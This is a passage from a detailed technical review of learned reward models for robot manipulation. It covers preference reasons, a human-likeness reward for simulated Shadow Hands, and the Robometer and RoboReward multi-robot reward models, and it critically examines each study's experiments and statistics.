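| Pick larger cube (images, 2 tasks) | 17% | 17% | 71% |
| Pick larger cube (images, 4 tasks) | 17% | 53% | 96% |
| Push puck (images, 2 tasks) | 23% | 37% | 79% |
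| Push puck past wall (images, 2 tasks) | 11% | 23% | 90% |

Scores far below 50% mean that the model was following the colour. Before the swap, all the cube models had chosen correctly at least 83% of the time. The reasons made a large difference, particularly with images, and how the model used them also mattered. With two image tasks, a baseline that learned to predict the stated quality as a second score reached only 29% on picking.

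Hwang and colleagues also found that reasons could help without much extra work for raters. When a quarter of the 1,000 comparisons per task had reasons, accuracy on the first test in the table was 78%, compared with 82% when all of them did. Replacing the single stock phrase with 16 paraphrases raised accuracy to 87%. Training on 200 comparisons with reasons led to higher accuracy (73%) than training on 2,000 without (69%), which suggests that the extra comparisons mostly repeated the same misleading colour cue.

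The rewards also led to better policies. In the puck tasks, reward accuracy on tests that differed from the training data correlated at 0.92 with policy success. Accuracy on comparisons that break the misleading pattern may therefore predict policy success well, even though Tien and colleagues found that accuracy on familiar comparisons predicts little. Transfer to a new task was weaker. Accuracy on picking up and placing a puck, which the model had not trained on, rose only from 55% to 66%.

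These tests don't show that the method can still learn the wrong visual feature. The encoder has no built-in knowledge of what "larger" looks like, so if the larger cube were red in every task, it could put redness along the "larger" direction and satisfy every term of the loss. The reasons helped because the same words appeared in tasks with opposite colours, so size was the only feature that fitted all of them. The language model must also represent the reason as related to the task description, since a ψ orthogonal to θ would contribute nothing to the score. The cube tasks met this condition easily because their descriptions already mentioned "the larger cube".

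A program wrote all the preferences and reasons, and its reasons were always relevant to the true reward. But people may name the most obvious difference instead of the one that influenced their choice, or may not know why they preferred a video.

### What each method asks of the rater

RAPL's raters watch three videos and put them in order without having to explain why, which suits qualities that people recognise but can't describe. At the pace Tian and colleagues reported for a real arm, though, 150 rankings would take about six hours. Someone also has to record the expert videos, which could be hard for a task that no one can demonstrate well.

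ReCouPLe doesn't need expert videos. Raters choose between two trajectories and sometimes add a few words explaining why. At the pace of Ding and colleagues' raters, 1,000 comparisons would take three to six hours, plus the time to write 250 reasons. But ReCouPLe needs comparisons from several tasks that differ in which features occur together. The two methods haven't been tested on the same task, so we can't tell from these figures which would need less work for the same result.

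A rater who ranks videos can correct the reward model's mistake about the bent elbow only if some of the gentle landings happen with a straight elbow. If the rater gives reasons instead, they can write "it landed softly", but the model must already have been trained on those words in another task, where soft landings and bent elbows didn't go together.

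## A human-likeness reward for robot hands

A reward model can't learn to favour bent elbows if its input contains no data about elbows. Ding and colleagues gave their reward model only data about a robot hand's joints, because they wanted a single reward that would make the hand move more like a human one in any task, with any object.

Reinforcement learning often produces strange movements in robot hands. A hand with many joints can complete a task in many ways, and the task reward doesn't favour the natural ones. After throwing an object, for example, the fingers may twist around each other, which doesn't reduce the reward because the object has already left the hand. Ding and colleagues argue that people would trust such a robot less and feel less safe near it. They also expect natural movements to use less energy and put less strain on the joints.

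### Ten policies per task

The experiments used Bi-DexHands, a collection of simulated tasks such as unscrewing a bottle cap, opening a door and throwing an object from one hand to the other. All but one of the 20 tasks involve two Shadow Hands, which are five-fingered robot hands about the size of a person's. Each hand has 24 joints, and the policy controls 20 of them directly. In most of the tasks the hands can also move and turn in space, so the policy outputs 52 numbers at every step.

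The researchers trained ten policies per task and, as described earlier, penalised each one for acting like those before it. The penalty is the average, over the earlier policies πᵢ, of

−1 / (1 + log πᵢ(a | s)),

where a is an action that the new policy takes in state s. If an earlier policy gives that action a log-probability of −3, the penalty is 0.5. At −11 it is only 0.1, and making the action even less likely hardly reduces it. The new policy therefore gains a lot by not copying an old one, but little by becoming ever stranger. (The formula breaks down at a log-probability of −1, where it divides by zero. With continuous actions, this can happen once an earlier policy has very little randomness left.)

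The average distance between trajectories grew modestly, by 11% for handing over an object, 7% for throwing and catching, and less than 1% for taking the cap off a pen. Success rates were higher on two of these tasks, but they varied so much between policies trained in the same way that the difference could be luck.

The first round produced about 12,300 trajectories from policies at different stages of training. The researchers kept only trajectories from stages at which the policy could complete the task. This selection may have mattered more than the diversity penalty, because if one hand in a comparison had dropped the object, raters might have chosen the other for that reason alone. Three tasks, including swinging a cup, were excluded because they were too hard for the policies.

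Five raters then made 1,000 comparisons in each of four rounds, or about 59 per task per round, each time choosing the video in which the hands looked more human-like. Between rounds, the researchers retrained the reward model on all the answers so far, tuned the policies with it for 5,000 episodes and recorded about 4,100 new trajectories.

The cup task also shows a limit of learning from comparisons. None of the policies trained for it moved like a human, even after the researchers had specified good starting poses and worked hard on the task reward. Raters could only have chosen between unnatural attempts, and Ding and colleagues doubt that many more rounds would have helped.

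### A reward model for fingers alone

The reward model is a plain neural network. For each of eight consecutive steps, it receives the positions of one hand's 24 joints and the 20 commands to its motors, which makes (24 + 20) × 8 = 352 numbers. A typical two-handed task has 428 observations and 52 controls per step, so a model that received all of them for eight steps would have 3,840 inputs. A model with fewer inputs needs fewer labels, which helps here because 4,000 comparisons are not many for a neural network.

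This choice also makes the reward independent of the task. The input leaves out the object, the goal and the hand's position in space, so a finger movement gets the same score whether the hand is holding a pen or pushing a block. One model can therefore train on comparisons from all 17 tasks and score hands in tasks that no rater has judged. It also cannot learn misleading cues from an object's colour or position.

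The drawback is that the model has no information about whether a movement suits the object. Nearly straight fingers look natural when a hand pushes a block but not when it unscrews a cap. A hand that drops a plate may open its fingers exactly like one that has just set a plate down. Where the raters' answers depended on such differences, the model could only learn an average. The input also limits the model to the Shadow Hand, because other robot hands have different joints.

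People judge naturalness by more than finger movement. In *EMOTION* (2024), participants explained what made a humanoid robot's gestures look natural or unnatural. Several mentioned jerky movement, which eight steps of joint positions can reveal, at least in the fingers. They also mentioned where the hand was, which way it faced and when the fingers moved. One said that people tend not to finish a gesture until the hand is in the right place. Ding and colleagues' reward model can't learn this because it has no data on the hand's position. They assumed that finger movements matter most in these tasks, which is reasonable, since a gesture is meant to be watched and a grasp usually isn't. *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot handwriting, cites research in which perceived naturalness also depended on speed and force, and people's perceptions differed substantially.

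Every eight-step window gets the label of the whole video, so many windows have labels that don't fit them. The network's last layer limits the effect of these bad labels by keeping every score between −1 and 1. Two windows' scores can therefore differ by at most 2, so the model never predicts more than an 88% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring one. The limit also restricts reward hacking, because a policy can't get an enormous reward from a single odd pose that the model scores too highly.

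### Adding human-likeness to the task reward

The learned reward doesn't replace the task reward. At each step, the policy receives

r = r_task + α · c · r_human,

where r_human is the reward model's score for the last eight steps, c is the size of the average task reward, updated during training, and α is a constant. In one of the experiments, α was 0.2. If the task reward averages 0.5 per step, the score then has a weight of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Changing a twisted grip that scores −0.6 into a relaxed one that scores 0.4 would earn an extra 0.1 per step. That is worthwhile if the hand still catches the ball, but not if it starts dropping it.

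The factor c lets the same α work for tasks whose rewards have very different sizes. It also reduces the weight on human-likeness if the policy gets worse at a task with positive rewards, because the average task reward falls. In tests with and without this factor, the adaptive version with a small α usually gave the best combination of task success and human-likeness.

Ding and colleagues also tried a formula that is common in training language models, with β = 20:

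r = r_human − β · log [π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)].

Here π₀ is the original policy, and the second term penalises the new policy for making actions more likely than they were under π₀. There is no task reward, so only this penalty can preserve the policy's ability to do the task. It failed to do so on the three tasks tested. The policies earned more human-likeness reward than with the first formula, but their task rewards were very small and did not recover.

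The researchers attribute this to the learned reward measuring something other than task success. People rating a language model judge the whole answer, including whether it is correct, so a higher learned reward usually means a better answer. But a robot hand can move its fingers gracefully while the ball falls past them, and the reward model has no data about the ball.

That probably explains most of the failure, but the result is still surprising. With β = 20, making an action twice as likely adds a penalty of about 14, while r_human can never exceed 1. Such a heavy penalty should have kept the policy very close to the original, and larger values of β gave similar results. Something in the training set-up may have contributed. Because the experiment removed the task reward and added the penalty at the same time, it doesn't show that the penalty itself does harm. It does show that this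 human-likeness reward needs a task reward beside it.

### What the raters preferred

The five raters evaluated the policies by comparing videos of the tuned and original versions, making 500 judgements for each row of the table. The last column leaves out "not sure" answers.

| Comparison | Tuned policy preferred | Original preferred | Not sure | Tuned policy's share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
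| After round 1, 17 trained tasks | 25.1% | 22.2% | 52.7% | 53% |
| After round 4, 17 trained tasks | 35.7% | 13.4% | 50.9% | 73% |
| After round 4, 4 new tasks | 24.9% | 13.0% | 62.1% | 66% |

After one round of tuning, raters chose the tuned policy in 53% of about 236 clear answers, which is well within chance. After four rounds, raters who had a preference chose it nearly three times out of four. The 22.3% improvement that the paper lists among its contributions is the share of all answers that favored the tuned policy (35.7%) minus the share that favored the other policy (13.4%). About half of the answers were "not sure", so the tuning often made no difference that raters could see clearly. The instructions contributed to this by asking raters to state a preference only when the difference was obvious.

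The change was also fairly broad, with raters preferring the tuned policy on 7 of the 17 tasks after the first round and on 15 after the fourth. The clearest case was taking the cap off a pen, where they chose the tuned policy 74% of the time and never chose the original. In the grasp-and-place task, they chose the original slightly more often (29% to 26%). Each task had only about 30 judgements, so most of the differences between tasks mean little.

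The four new tasks are variations on the trained ones, with a different object or movement goal. Two are catching a pen, one is placing an egg, and in the fourth each hand throws an object that the other must catch. The raters preferred the tuned policies on all four, although by smaller margins, which is good evidence that the reward carries over to similar tasks with the same hand. Neither policy succeeded at the double-throw task, so there the raters were comparing the style of failed attempts.

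### The effect on task success

Tuning reduced the average success rate on the trained tasks from 0.55 to 0.47. About 42% of that fall came from the score on a single task, turning an object to a target orientation with one hand, which dropped from 0.98 ± 0.94 to 0.40 ± 0.20. Ding and colleagues, however, describe the overall fall as a trade-off between human-likeness and completing the task.

The first of these numbers can't be an ordinary success rate. If every policy's rate is between 0 and 1 and the average is 0.98, the standard deviation can't be much above 0.14. The number is probably based on a count of consecutive successes, which can exceed 1. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) used that score for a Shadow Hand task with the same goal and the same numbers of observations and controls. If Ding and colleagues' task used it too, the task shouldn't be part of an average of success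 rates.

Without that task, average success fell from 53% to 48%. Success fell on ten of the remaining 16 tasks, rose on four and stayed the same on two. A loss of about five percentage points is therefore a better estimate than eight, and it is probably real. The largest falls were from 82% to 61% for grasp-and-place and from 21% to 3% for opening a door inwards. Tuning didn't make the grasp-and-place movement look any better to the raters. The pen-cap task had the largest gains in both preference and success, which rose from 66% to 78%.

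Average success on the new tasks was 0.48 before tuning and 0.47 after. The paper points out that success rose on two of them, but the increases were one and three points, far smaller than the differences between individual policies.

### Energy penalties as an alternative

If human-like movement is mostly economical movement, an engineer could penalise effort directly and do without raters. Ding and colleagues tested this with two penalties that other researchers had used for robot hands. With τ for the joints' torques (turning forces) and q̇ for their speeds, the penalties were

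0.01 · |τ|² and 0.02 · τ · q̇,

both scaled to the size of the task reward. The first discourages strong forces and the second discourages energy use.

| Task (success rate) | Original policy | Learned reward | Energy penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw and catch | 74% | 62% | 63% |
| Hand over an object | 83% | 79% | 78% |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 63% | 58% | 0% |
| Take the cap off a pen | 66% | 78% | 38% |
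| Average | 71% | 69% | 45% |

The penalties did as well as the learned reward on the first two tasks and much worse on the other two. In the bottle task, the penalties kept the fingers almost straight, which takes little effort but doesn't turn the cap. A uniform penalty on force discourages the firm grip this task requires, whereas a reward learned from videos of successful attempts is unlikely to.

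But this comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers report only one pair of penalty weights, and lower weights might not have hurt performance on the bottle task. The penalised policies also seem to have trained with the penalties from the start, while the other policies learned the task before the human-likeness reward was added. An early penalty on force could prevent a policy from learning to unscrew a cap.

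Ding and colleagues say the penalties didn't make the hands look human, and show twisted fingers in the catching task and oddly stretched ones in two others. But this was their own assessment of a few pictures. Having the five raters judge the penalised policies would have been a fairer test, and would also have shown how much of what the raters liked was simply less movement.

### Five raters and one real hand

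The five people who graded the policies were the same people who had trained the reward model. This is a sensible way to test whether the model learned their preferences, but it can't show that the result is the "universal human prior" in the paper's title. That would require the approval of people who had no part in the training. By the end of the fourth round, the raters had made about 800 comparisons each on average, and they may well have adopted a shared rule of thumb, such as looking for crossed fingers, that a newcomer wouldn't apply. In results for two of the tasks, most raters agreed with the group's overall ranking of the policies, but some didn't. The raters had watched different videos, so differing preferences may not explain the disagreement.

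Extra training could explain some of the improvement. For the new tasks, the original policies trained for 50,000 episodes, and tuning added 20,000. The task reward already contains a small penalty for large actions, so 20,000 more episodes on that reward alone might also have made the hands' movements calmer. Comparing the tuned policies with originals trained for equally long would show whether it did.

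The researchers also tested the policies on a real Shadow Hand mounted on a robot arm. In one task the hand pulled the cap off a pen fixed to the table, and in the other it pushed a cube to a target. The tuned policies moved more smoothly and did better at both tasks. Ding and colleagues suggest that human-like movement helps policies transfer from simulation to real hardware. That is plausible, because real motors can't follow abrupt commands as closely as simulated ones. But the researchers show only two trials per policy on each task and give no success rates. They also say that tuning won't improve performance in general.

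The evidence for the method is therefore strongest in simulation, where there is the most data. A few thousand comparisons changed how the simulated hands moved, and the same raters noticed and liked the change. The evidence is much weaker that other people would like it too, or that the method would work on real hands.

### Later judgements of robot hands

Few researchers have since trained rewards for multi-fingered hands on people's judgements, and those who have mostly asked about success instead of human-likeness. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) compared crowd workers' labels with scripted ones on the Adroit tasks, in which a simulated hand turns a pen, opens a door or uses a hammer. The policies learned from fixed recordings, with two types of reward model. Crowd labels were about as useful as scripted labels for these tasks. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, crowd labels led to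 average scores of 40.2 and 42.2, and scripted labels to 42.4 and 41.6.

The recordings and the learning algorithm mattered far more than the source of the labels. Every reward model led to scores above 100 with recordings of an expert policy, but scores on the hammer task were close to 1 with recordings of people. A second learning algorithm averaged less than 6 with any of the learned rewards. Oddly, the first algorithm averaged only 2.1 with the benchmark's own reward, so these scores depend on details of the training that have little to do with preferences.

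Yu and colleagues used a language model to reduce the number of comparisons. The language model writes six reward functions as code, and a separate policy trains on each. A person watches videos of the six policies and picks the best and the worst. The language model then receives the code for those two, along with records of how the rewards changed during training, and writes six new functions. Five rounds take the equivalent of 49 comparisons.

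They tested the method on a Shadow Hand and a four-fingered Allegro Hand. Each hand had to turn an object to one target orientation after another, and the score was the number of consecutive successes. The table shows the best of five runs. In the third row, the simulated rater used the true score to choose the best and worst videos.

| Method | Shadow Hand | Allegro Hand |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, 15,000 simulated comparisons | 0.2 | 0.3 |
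| Language model, no feedback | 9.5 | 23.9 |
| Language model, simulated rater | 13.2 | 25.0 |
| Language model, human volunteers | 10.7 | 24.1 |

Most of the improvement came from the language model's reward functions, which already far outperformed a reward network trained from scratch on 15,000 comparisons before any feedback was added. With the volunteers' feedback, successes rose by 1.2 on the Shadow Hand and 0.2 on the Allegro Hand. The standard deviations without feedback were 2.4 and 7.9, so these results don't show that the feedback helped with either hand.

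This may be because of the task. Volunteers found it hard to see how far the object was from its target, so they mainly watched how often the target changed, which a program could count exactly. Human judgement should be more useful for qualities that can't be counted, and it was when the researchers asked for a simulated humanoid to jump like a real person. In that test, 17 of 20 people preferred the version trained with feedback. Nobody seems to have tried the same approach for human-like finger movement. It would be slow, since new policies have to train in every round and each experiment with a volunteer took two to three days. The experiments used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write the reward functions, and current language models would probably write better ones from the start.

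A person's preference can also concern the purpose of a grasp. *EvolvingGrasp* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that generates still poses for a Shadow Hand around an object. A person can mark some poses as preferred, and the program then shifts towards those and away from the others, without a separate reward model. In the published examples, the program learned to generate poses that hold a camera without covering the lens and a spray bottle without blocking the nozzle. Ding and colleagues' reward can't express either preference, because its input doesn't include the object.

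But these examples are only pictures. The measured results come from automatic labels, which marked a grasp as good if the object stayed in place when pushed from six directions. Tuning on those labels changed the success rate by between −1.0 and +4.7 percentage points across four datasets and three settings, with an average gain of 1.6 points. It is still unclear how well the method learns what people prefer.

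### Human movement instead of human judgement

Most recent work gets human-like movement by copying recordings of people. *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) converts recorded hand movements into movements for a robot hand and uses them to guide reinforcement learning, which simplifies the reward. *Towards Affordance-Aware Robotic Dexterous Grasping with Human-like Priors* (2025) rewards a robot hand for keeping its fingers close to recorded human finger positions and penalizes it for using too much power. A similar penalty failed on Ding and colleagues' bottle cap, but here the recording also specifies what the fingers should do.

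Human-like finger positions don't guarantee a human-like grip. In *DexDuet*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot can move an object along the right path while touching the wrong part of it or letting its fingers slide. They add two hand-written rewards to the usual ones. The first compares the robot's palm and finger directions and fingertip gaps with those of the person in a demonstration. The second compares where the palm and each finger touch the object. Their method preserved the person's contacts better than the baseline in 117 of 122 pairs of runs that moved the object about equally accurately.

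These rewards include the object, which Ding and colleagues left out. They also refer to fingers and palms instead of particular joints, so Zhang and colleagues could use them on several makes of hand. Copying a demonstration also avoids the problem of the swinging cup, because the example of human-like movement doesn't have to come from the robot. However, somebody must record a demonstration of each task, including the exact positions of the hands and the object.

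People can also take control when a robot hand goes wrong. *DexHiL* (2026) reports that these interventions consistently improved success on a real robot. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) combines takeovers with reinforcement learning on the real hand, and its policies succeeded in all 20 trials on each of five tasks, including tool use and turning an object within the hand. This is much stronger evidence from real hardware than any of the preference studies offer, but it is about success, not how the movement looks.

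Such results are still rare for hands. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, found few projects that train hands using people's corrections, and notes that suitable hardware is expensive. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), almost all the evidence on improving policies through reinforcement learning on real robots comes from grippers. Hands with 20 or more joints wear out and need safety limits, which makes it difficult to run thousands of practice attempts. Ding and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting all their comparisons in simulation.

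## Reward models trained on many robots

Ding and colleagues' reward model is tied to one hand, but a model that receives video and a written instruction can be used with different robots, because a camera produces the same kind of input whichever robot it films. In 2026, several groups each trained a reward model on recordings of many robots, so that a laboratory with a new task could use it without collecting its own labels. RoboReward appeared in January and Robometer in March, and Liang and colleagues presented Robometer at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July. Both are built on Qwen3-VL, an openly released vision-language model from Alibaba, and both learned mostly from labels that did not come from raters.

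### Progress as a reward

These models mainly predict task progress, from 0 at the start to 1 when the task is done. Labeling successful demonstrations takes almost no work, because a program computes the labels as if progress were steady. Frame t of a video with T frames gets the label t/T. In a 40-frame video of a robot putting a plate on a table, frame 10 gets 0.25 and frame 30 gets 0.75.

The labels are rough. If the demonstrator hesitates for ten frames, the label still rises by 0.25. Like success labels, progress labels don't measure how gently the plate landed.

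Liang and colleagues were more concerned about failed attempts. If a robot carries a plate halfway, drops it and picks it up again, nobody can say exactly how much progress each frame represents, and labelling such videos by hand is expensive. Researchers who train reward models only on progress labels therefore leave out most failures. But a policy fails often while it is learning, so the reward model will have to score many failures.

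### Three training signals

Robometer has 4 billion parameters. It receives an instruction and one or two videos, each reduced to eight frames so that the network can't use a video's length as a clue to its quality. After each frame of the first video, it outputs the progress so far and the chance that the task is complete, using only the frames up to that point. After the second video, it outputs the chance that the first video shows the better attempt. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

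L = L_progress + L_success + L_preference.

The network predicts progress as a probability distribution over ten levels between 0 and 1, and the reward is the mean of that distribution. The success label is 1 once the task is finished and 0 before that, and training skips the ambiguous frames just before completion. The comparison loss is the usual cross-entropy on p, the predicted probability that the first video is better.

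The comparison loss looks like the Bradley-Terry loss, but the network computes p by processing both videos together, not from the difference between two separate scores. The policy's reward is the progress estimate, not p. The comparisons affect that estimate only because all three outputs share one network, whereas in the methods described earlier, the comparisons determined the reward directly.

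### Comparisons without raters

Robometer's training program makes its comparisons in three ways. One is to pair recordings of the same task with different outcomes, such as a successful demonstration and a failed attempt. The program marks the success as preferred, so the failure needs no progress labels.

Other pairs show different tasks. The program picks one of the two instructions and labels the matching video as preferred. If the other video is being scored, all its frames get a progress label of 0, however well the robot did the wrong task. In half of these pairs, both videos come from the same dataset, so that the network can't rely on differences in background or camera.

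Each remaining pair consists of a successful video and an altered copy. To make the copy, the program takes a stretch of the video and either reverses it or plays it forwards and then partly rewinds it. In a rewound plate video, the plate reaches the table and then rises again, and the progress labels fall as it rises. This imitates a robot undoing its own work, which is common in reinforcement learning. It probably teaches the network little about dropped plates, though, because a plate rising smoothly from a table looks nothing like a falling one.

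Only a few parts of this process use human judgement. The largest is RoboArena, where people test policies on Franka arms and score how far each attempt got. It supplies 12,379 of Robometer's 1,059,370 training videos, or 1.2%, though the collection also includes RoboReward's training set, which contains more RoboArena scores. The researchers also watched ten videos from each source to mark when the task was finished, because demonstrators often keep recording afterwards. This took at most two minutes per source, or 72 minutes for the 36 sources listed. In most of the other collections with failures, a simulator, an automatic checker or a vision-language model labelled the outcomes.

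The million videos cover 21 embodiments, but about 80% come from collections that consist mainly of expert demonstrations. Another 13% come from collections that deliberately mix good and bad attempts. Nearly three-quarters of those are simulated, so videos of real robots in mixed collections make up less than 4% of the total. The total also includes parts of longer recordings, so 34,098 recordings of one two-armed robot became 216,911 training videos.

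### RoboReward's five-point scale

RoboReward gives a whole attempt one score from 1 to 5. A 1 means nothing relevant to the task has changed, a 3 means the robot made good progress but missed a major requirement, a 4 means it missed one minor requirement, and a 5 means the task is complete. The score depends only on the final state, not on how the robot reached it.

Lee and colleagues also had too few failures to learn from. Most of their videos are demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a large shared collection of robot recordings, and each demonstration automatically got a score of 5. To produce lower scores, they kept the video and changed the instruction. In their example, a robot puts a pepper in a pot on a stove. The same video would show partial progress if the instruction were to put the pepper on a shelf, and no progress if the instruction were to clean the pot.

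GPT-5 mini described each video and planned instructions for which the video would earn each score from 1 to 4. A smaller language model wrote the instructions, and GPT-5 mini checked them and rejected inconsistent sets. The researchers also cut successful videos short, kept the original instruction and had GPT-5 mini check the lower scores.

Of the 45,072 training examples, 7,337 (16%) are RoboArena attempts with human scores converted from a 0–100 scale. The other scores are either 5s given automatically to demonstrations or scores produced by the language-model pipeline.

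People had a larger role in the test set, RoboRewardBench. For each example, one annotator saw the video, the instruction, the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's reasons for it, then accepted or rejected the score. The researchers discarded the rejected examples and kept 2,831 of the rest. This removed obvious mistakes, but approving a score is easier than choosing one, and the reasons may have swayed the annotators. Discarding the rejected examples probably also made the test easier.

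### How 22 models ranked

The researchers had 22 vision-language models, including their own two, score the test videos. The table shows the average error for nine of them, measured as the distance between a model's score and the accepted one. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2.

| Rank | Model | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena attempts |
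|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| 4 | RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 16 | Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 1.61 | 1.44 |

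GPT-5 mini's second place is hard to interpret because the model helped produce and check the labels. On the RoboArena attempts, where the scores originally came from people, it did slightly worse than the untuned Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters. RoboReward did best on those attempts too, which is better evidence that its training worked. However, the RoboArena attempts are only one of the benchmark's 23 equally weighted groups, though they contain more than a third of the examples. All the general-purpose models date from 2025, and current ones may well do better.

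Training the smaller RoboReward model without the changed instructions and shortened videos raised its error from 0.85 to 1.45 on the whole benchmark but left it at about 0.80 on the RoboArena attempts. Human scores for one type of robot were apparently not enough for the model to score other types accurately. Some of the difference may just come from familiarity with this kind of example, though, because the low-scoring examples outside RoboArena came from the same pipeline as the training data.

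### Testing a reward model on recordings

Average error requires a correct score for every attempt, which most recordings don't have. Liang and colleagues used several other measures on new recordings from three universities, made in scenes that none of the models had trained on. (The main text gives the number of recordings as 976, and an appendix table lists 571.)

One measure, *value-order correlation*, is the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos. Robometer scored 0.94 and both versions of RoboReward scored 0.88, where 1 is perfect. A model can score well without recognizing progress, because one that only counted frames would score 1.

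*Kendall's rank correlation* measures how consistently better attempts get higher final scores. It is the number of pairs of attempts in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of all pairs. Suppose a model ranks a success first, a failure second and a partial success third. Two pairs are right and one is wrong, so the correlation is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. Robometer scored 0.64, and the small and large RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47. Ties count as neither right nor wrong, which disadvantages RoboReward because it has only five possible scores and so produces more ties. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's smaller dataset, so much of its lead seems to come from the data.

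Robometer can also compare two videos. It picked the better attempt in 82.5% of pairs that differed in quality, and the video that matched the instruction in 97.6% of pairs that showed different tasks. Wang and colleagues' method of comparing final images, run with GPT-5 mini, was correct in 55.5% and 65.1% of these pairs, respectively.

In another test, each reward model scores every video against every instruction. A good model gives high scores only when the video and instruction match, while one that rewards any competent-looking movement also gives high scores to mismatched pairs. Of the models tested, Robometer separated matching from mismatched pairs most clearly.

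These measures can disagree badly. After the researchers fine-tuned plain Qwen3-VL on about 11,000 recordings of robot failures and successes, its correlation with time was 0.70, higher than the 0.65 that Robometer achieved on this dataset without fine-tuning. But its rank correlation was only 0.07, against Robometer's 0.44. It had learned that progress rises during a video, but could barely tell good attempts from bad ones. Fine-tuning Robometer in the same way raised its rank correlation to 0.79. (A benchmark from October, *RoboValue* (2026), covers both reward and progress models, in simulation and on real robots.)

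### What the comparisons add

Liang and colleagues trained Robometer without the comparisons, with comparisons but no failed attempts, and with both comparisons and failed attempts. They trained each version on a small simulated dataset and again on the full collection. The gap in the table is the average difference in final reward between successful and failed attempts.

| Training | Rank correlation, simulation | Gap, simulation | Rank correlation, new recordings | Gap, new recordings |
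|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comparisons | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Comparisons and failed attempts | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The comparisons raised the rank correlation on the new recordings by 0.23, even when every original video was a success. Adding real and simulated failures raised it by another 0.10, though some of that gain may come from having more data.

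The rewound videos seem to matter most. Without them, the full model's rank correlation on the new recordings fell from 0.64 to 0.48. It fell to 0.56 without the pairs that show different tasks, and to 0.59 without the pairs that differ in quality. The most useful comparisons are therefore easy to produce, but they involve no human judgement of the result.

Comparing both videos inside the network was also important. With the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which scores each video separately, the rank correlation was only 0.33, hardly better than training without comparisons. The researchers suspect that separate scores are harder to keep on a common scale across so many datasets. The result may not apply to a reward model for a single task, where a common scale is easier to achieve.

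### Policies trained on RoboReward's scores

Lee and colleagues tested the larger RoboReward model on a real WidowX arm with two tasks, putting a toy monkey on a towel and opening a drawer. They started with a diffusion policy that rarely succeeded and improved it with DSRL, a reinforcement learning method that leaves the policy unchanged and learns to choose the random noise it starts from. After each attempt, the reward came from a person, RoboReward or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained partly to judge robot progress.

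| Source of reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward's scores produced most of the improvement that human rewards did, without anyone having to judge the attempts. Over 20 trials each, the policies trained with RoboReward and with human rewards differed by five successes on the first task and two on the second, so luck may explain part of the difference. The people only marked whether each attempt had succeeded, so the experiment doesn't show how RoboReward compares with people at making finer judgments of quality.

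Gemini's errors were often basic. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 to one that opened it. When the researchers asked it to describe the closed-drawer video, it reported that the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled, which had not happened.

### Policies trained on Robometer's scores

Liang and colleagues used DSRL on a Franka arm to improve π0, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence. The robot had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. Robometer supplied the reward and detected when an attempt had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene. Until the task was done, the reward at each step was the predicted progress minus 1. Holding the bowl just above the table therefore earned nothing, which should discourage stalling.

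After about 40 minutes of practice with scores from Robometer, the success rate had risen from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% when the smaller RoboReward model supplied the scores. On a harder task, putting corn in a pot and then putting on the lid, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%.

The main difference between the two models was how often they mistook failures for successes. In the bowl task, RoboReward predicted success 51 times, and 45 of those predictions were wrong, often because the robot had moved a different object. Robometer predicted success 18 times and was always right. In the corn task, RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the corn had landed near the pot, and the policy trained with it kept dropping corn around the dish rack.

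The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward, which is designed to score finished attempts. Here it had to score attempts still in progress, which gave it many more chances to mark an attempt as successful too early. The comparison also used the smaller version of RoboReward. Still, training a robot without supervision requires a model that can detect when the task is done.

On two tasks with a small SO-101 arm, policies trained on fixed recordings of good and bad attempts succeeded 2.4 times as often with Robometer's rewards as with the best alternative. The researchers also used Robometer to pick 100 relevant clips from 615 unlabelled ones. A VLA fine-tuned on those clips succeeded, on average, 4.5 times as often as one fine-tuned on clips chosen by the best other method. Robometer was less reliable at spotting failures in 100 recordings from another Franka arm. Averaged over seven tasks,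 it caught 77% of the failures but also wrongly flagged 30% of the successes.

### Why a good test score may not improve a policy

Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models led to better policies on three simulated tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. But they mostly compared versions of one model from different stages of its training, which differed widely in quality, so the result is less helpful for choosing between two good models.

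Average error doesn't distinguish false successes, such as RoboReward's, from other scoring mistakes of the same size. Scoring a hopeless attempt 2 instead of 1 adds as much to the average as scoring a near miss 5 instead of 4, but only the second mistake rewards the policy as if it had finished the task. Reward hacking can then begin because training makes the overrated behaviour more common, as happened with the wrong drawers in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

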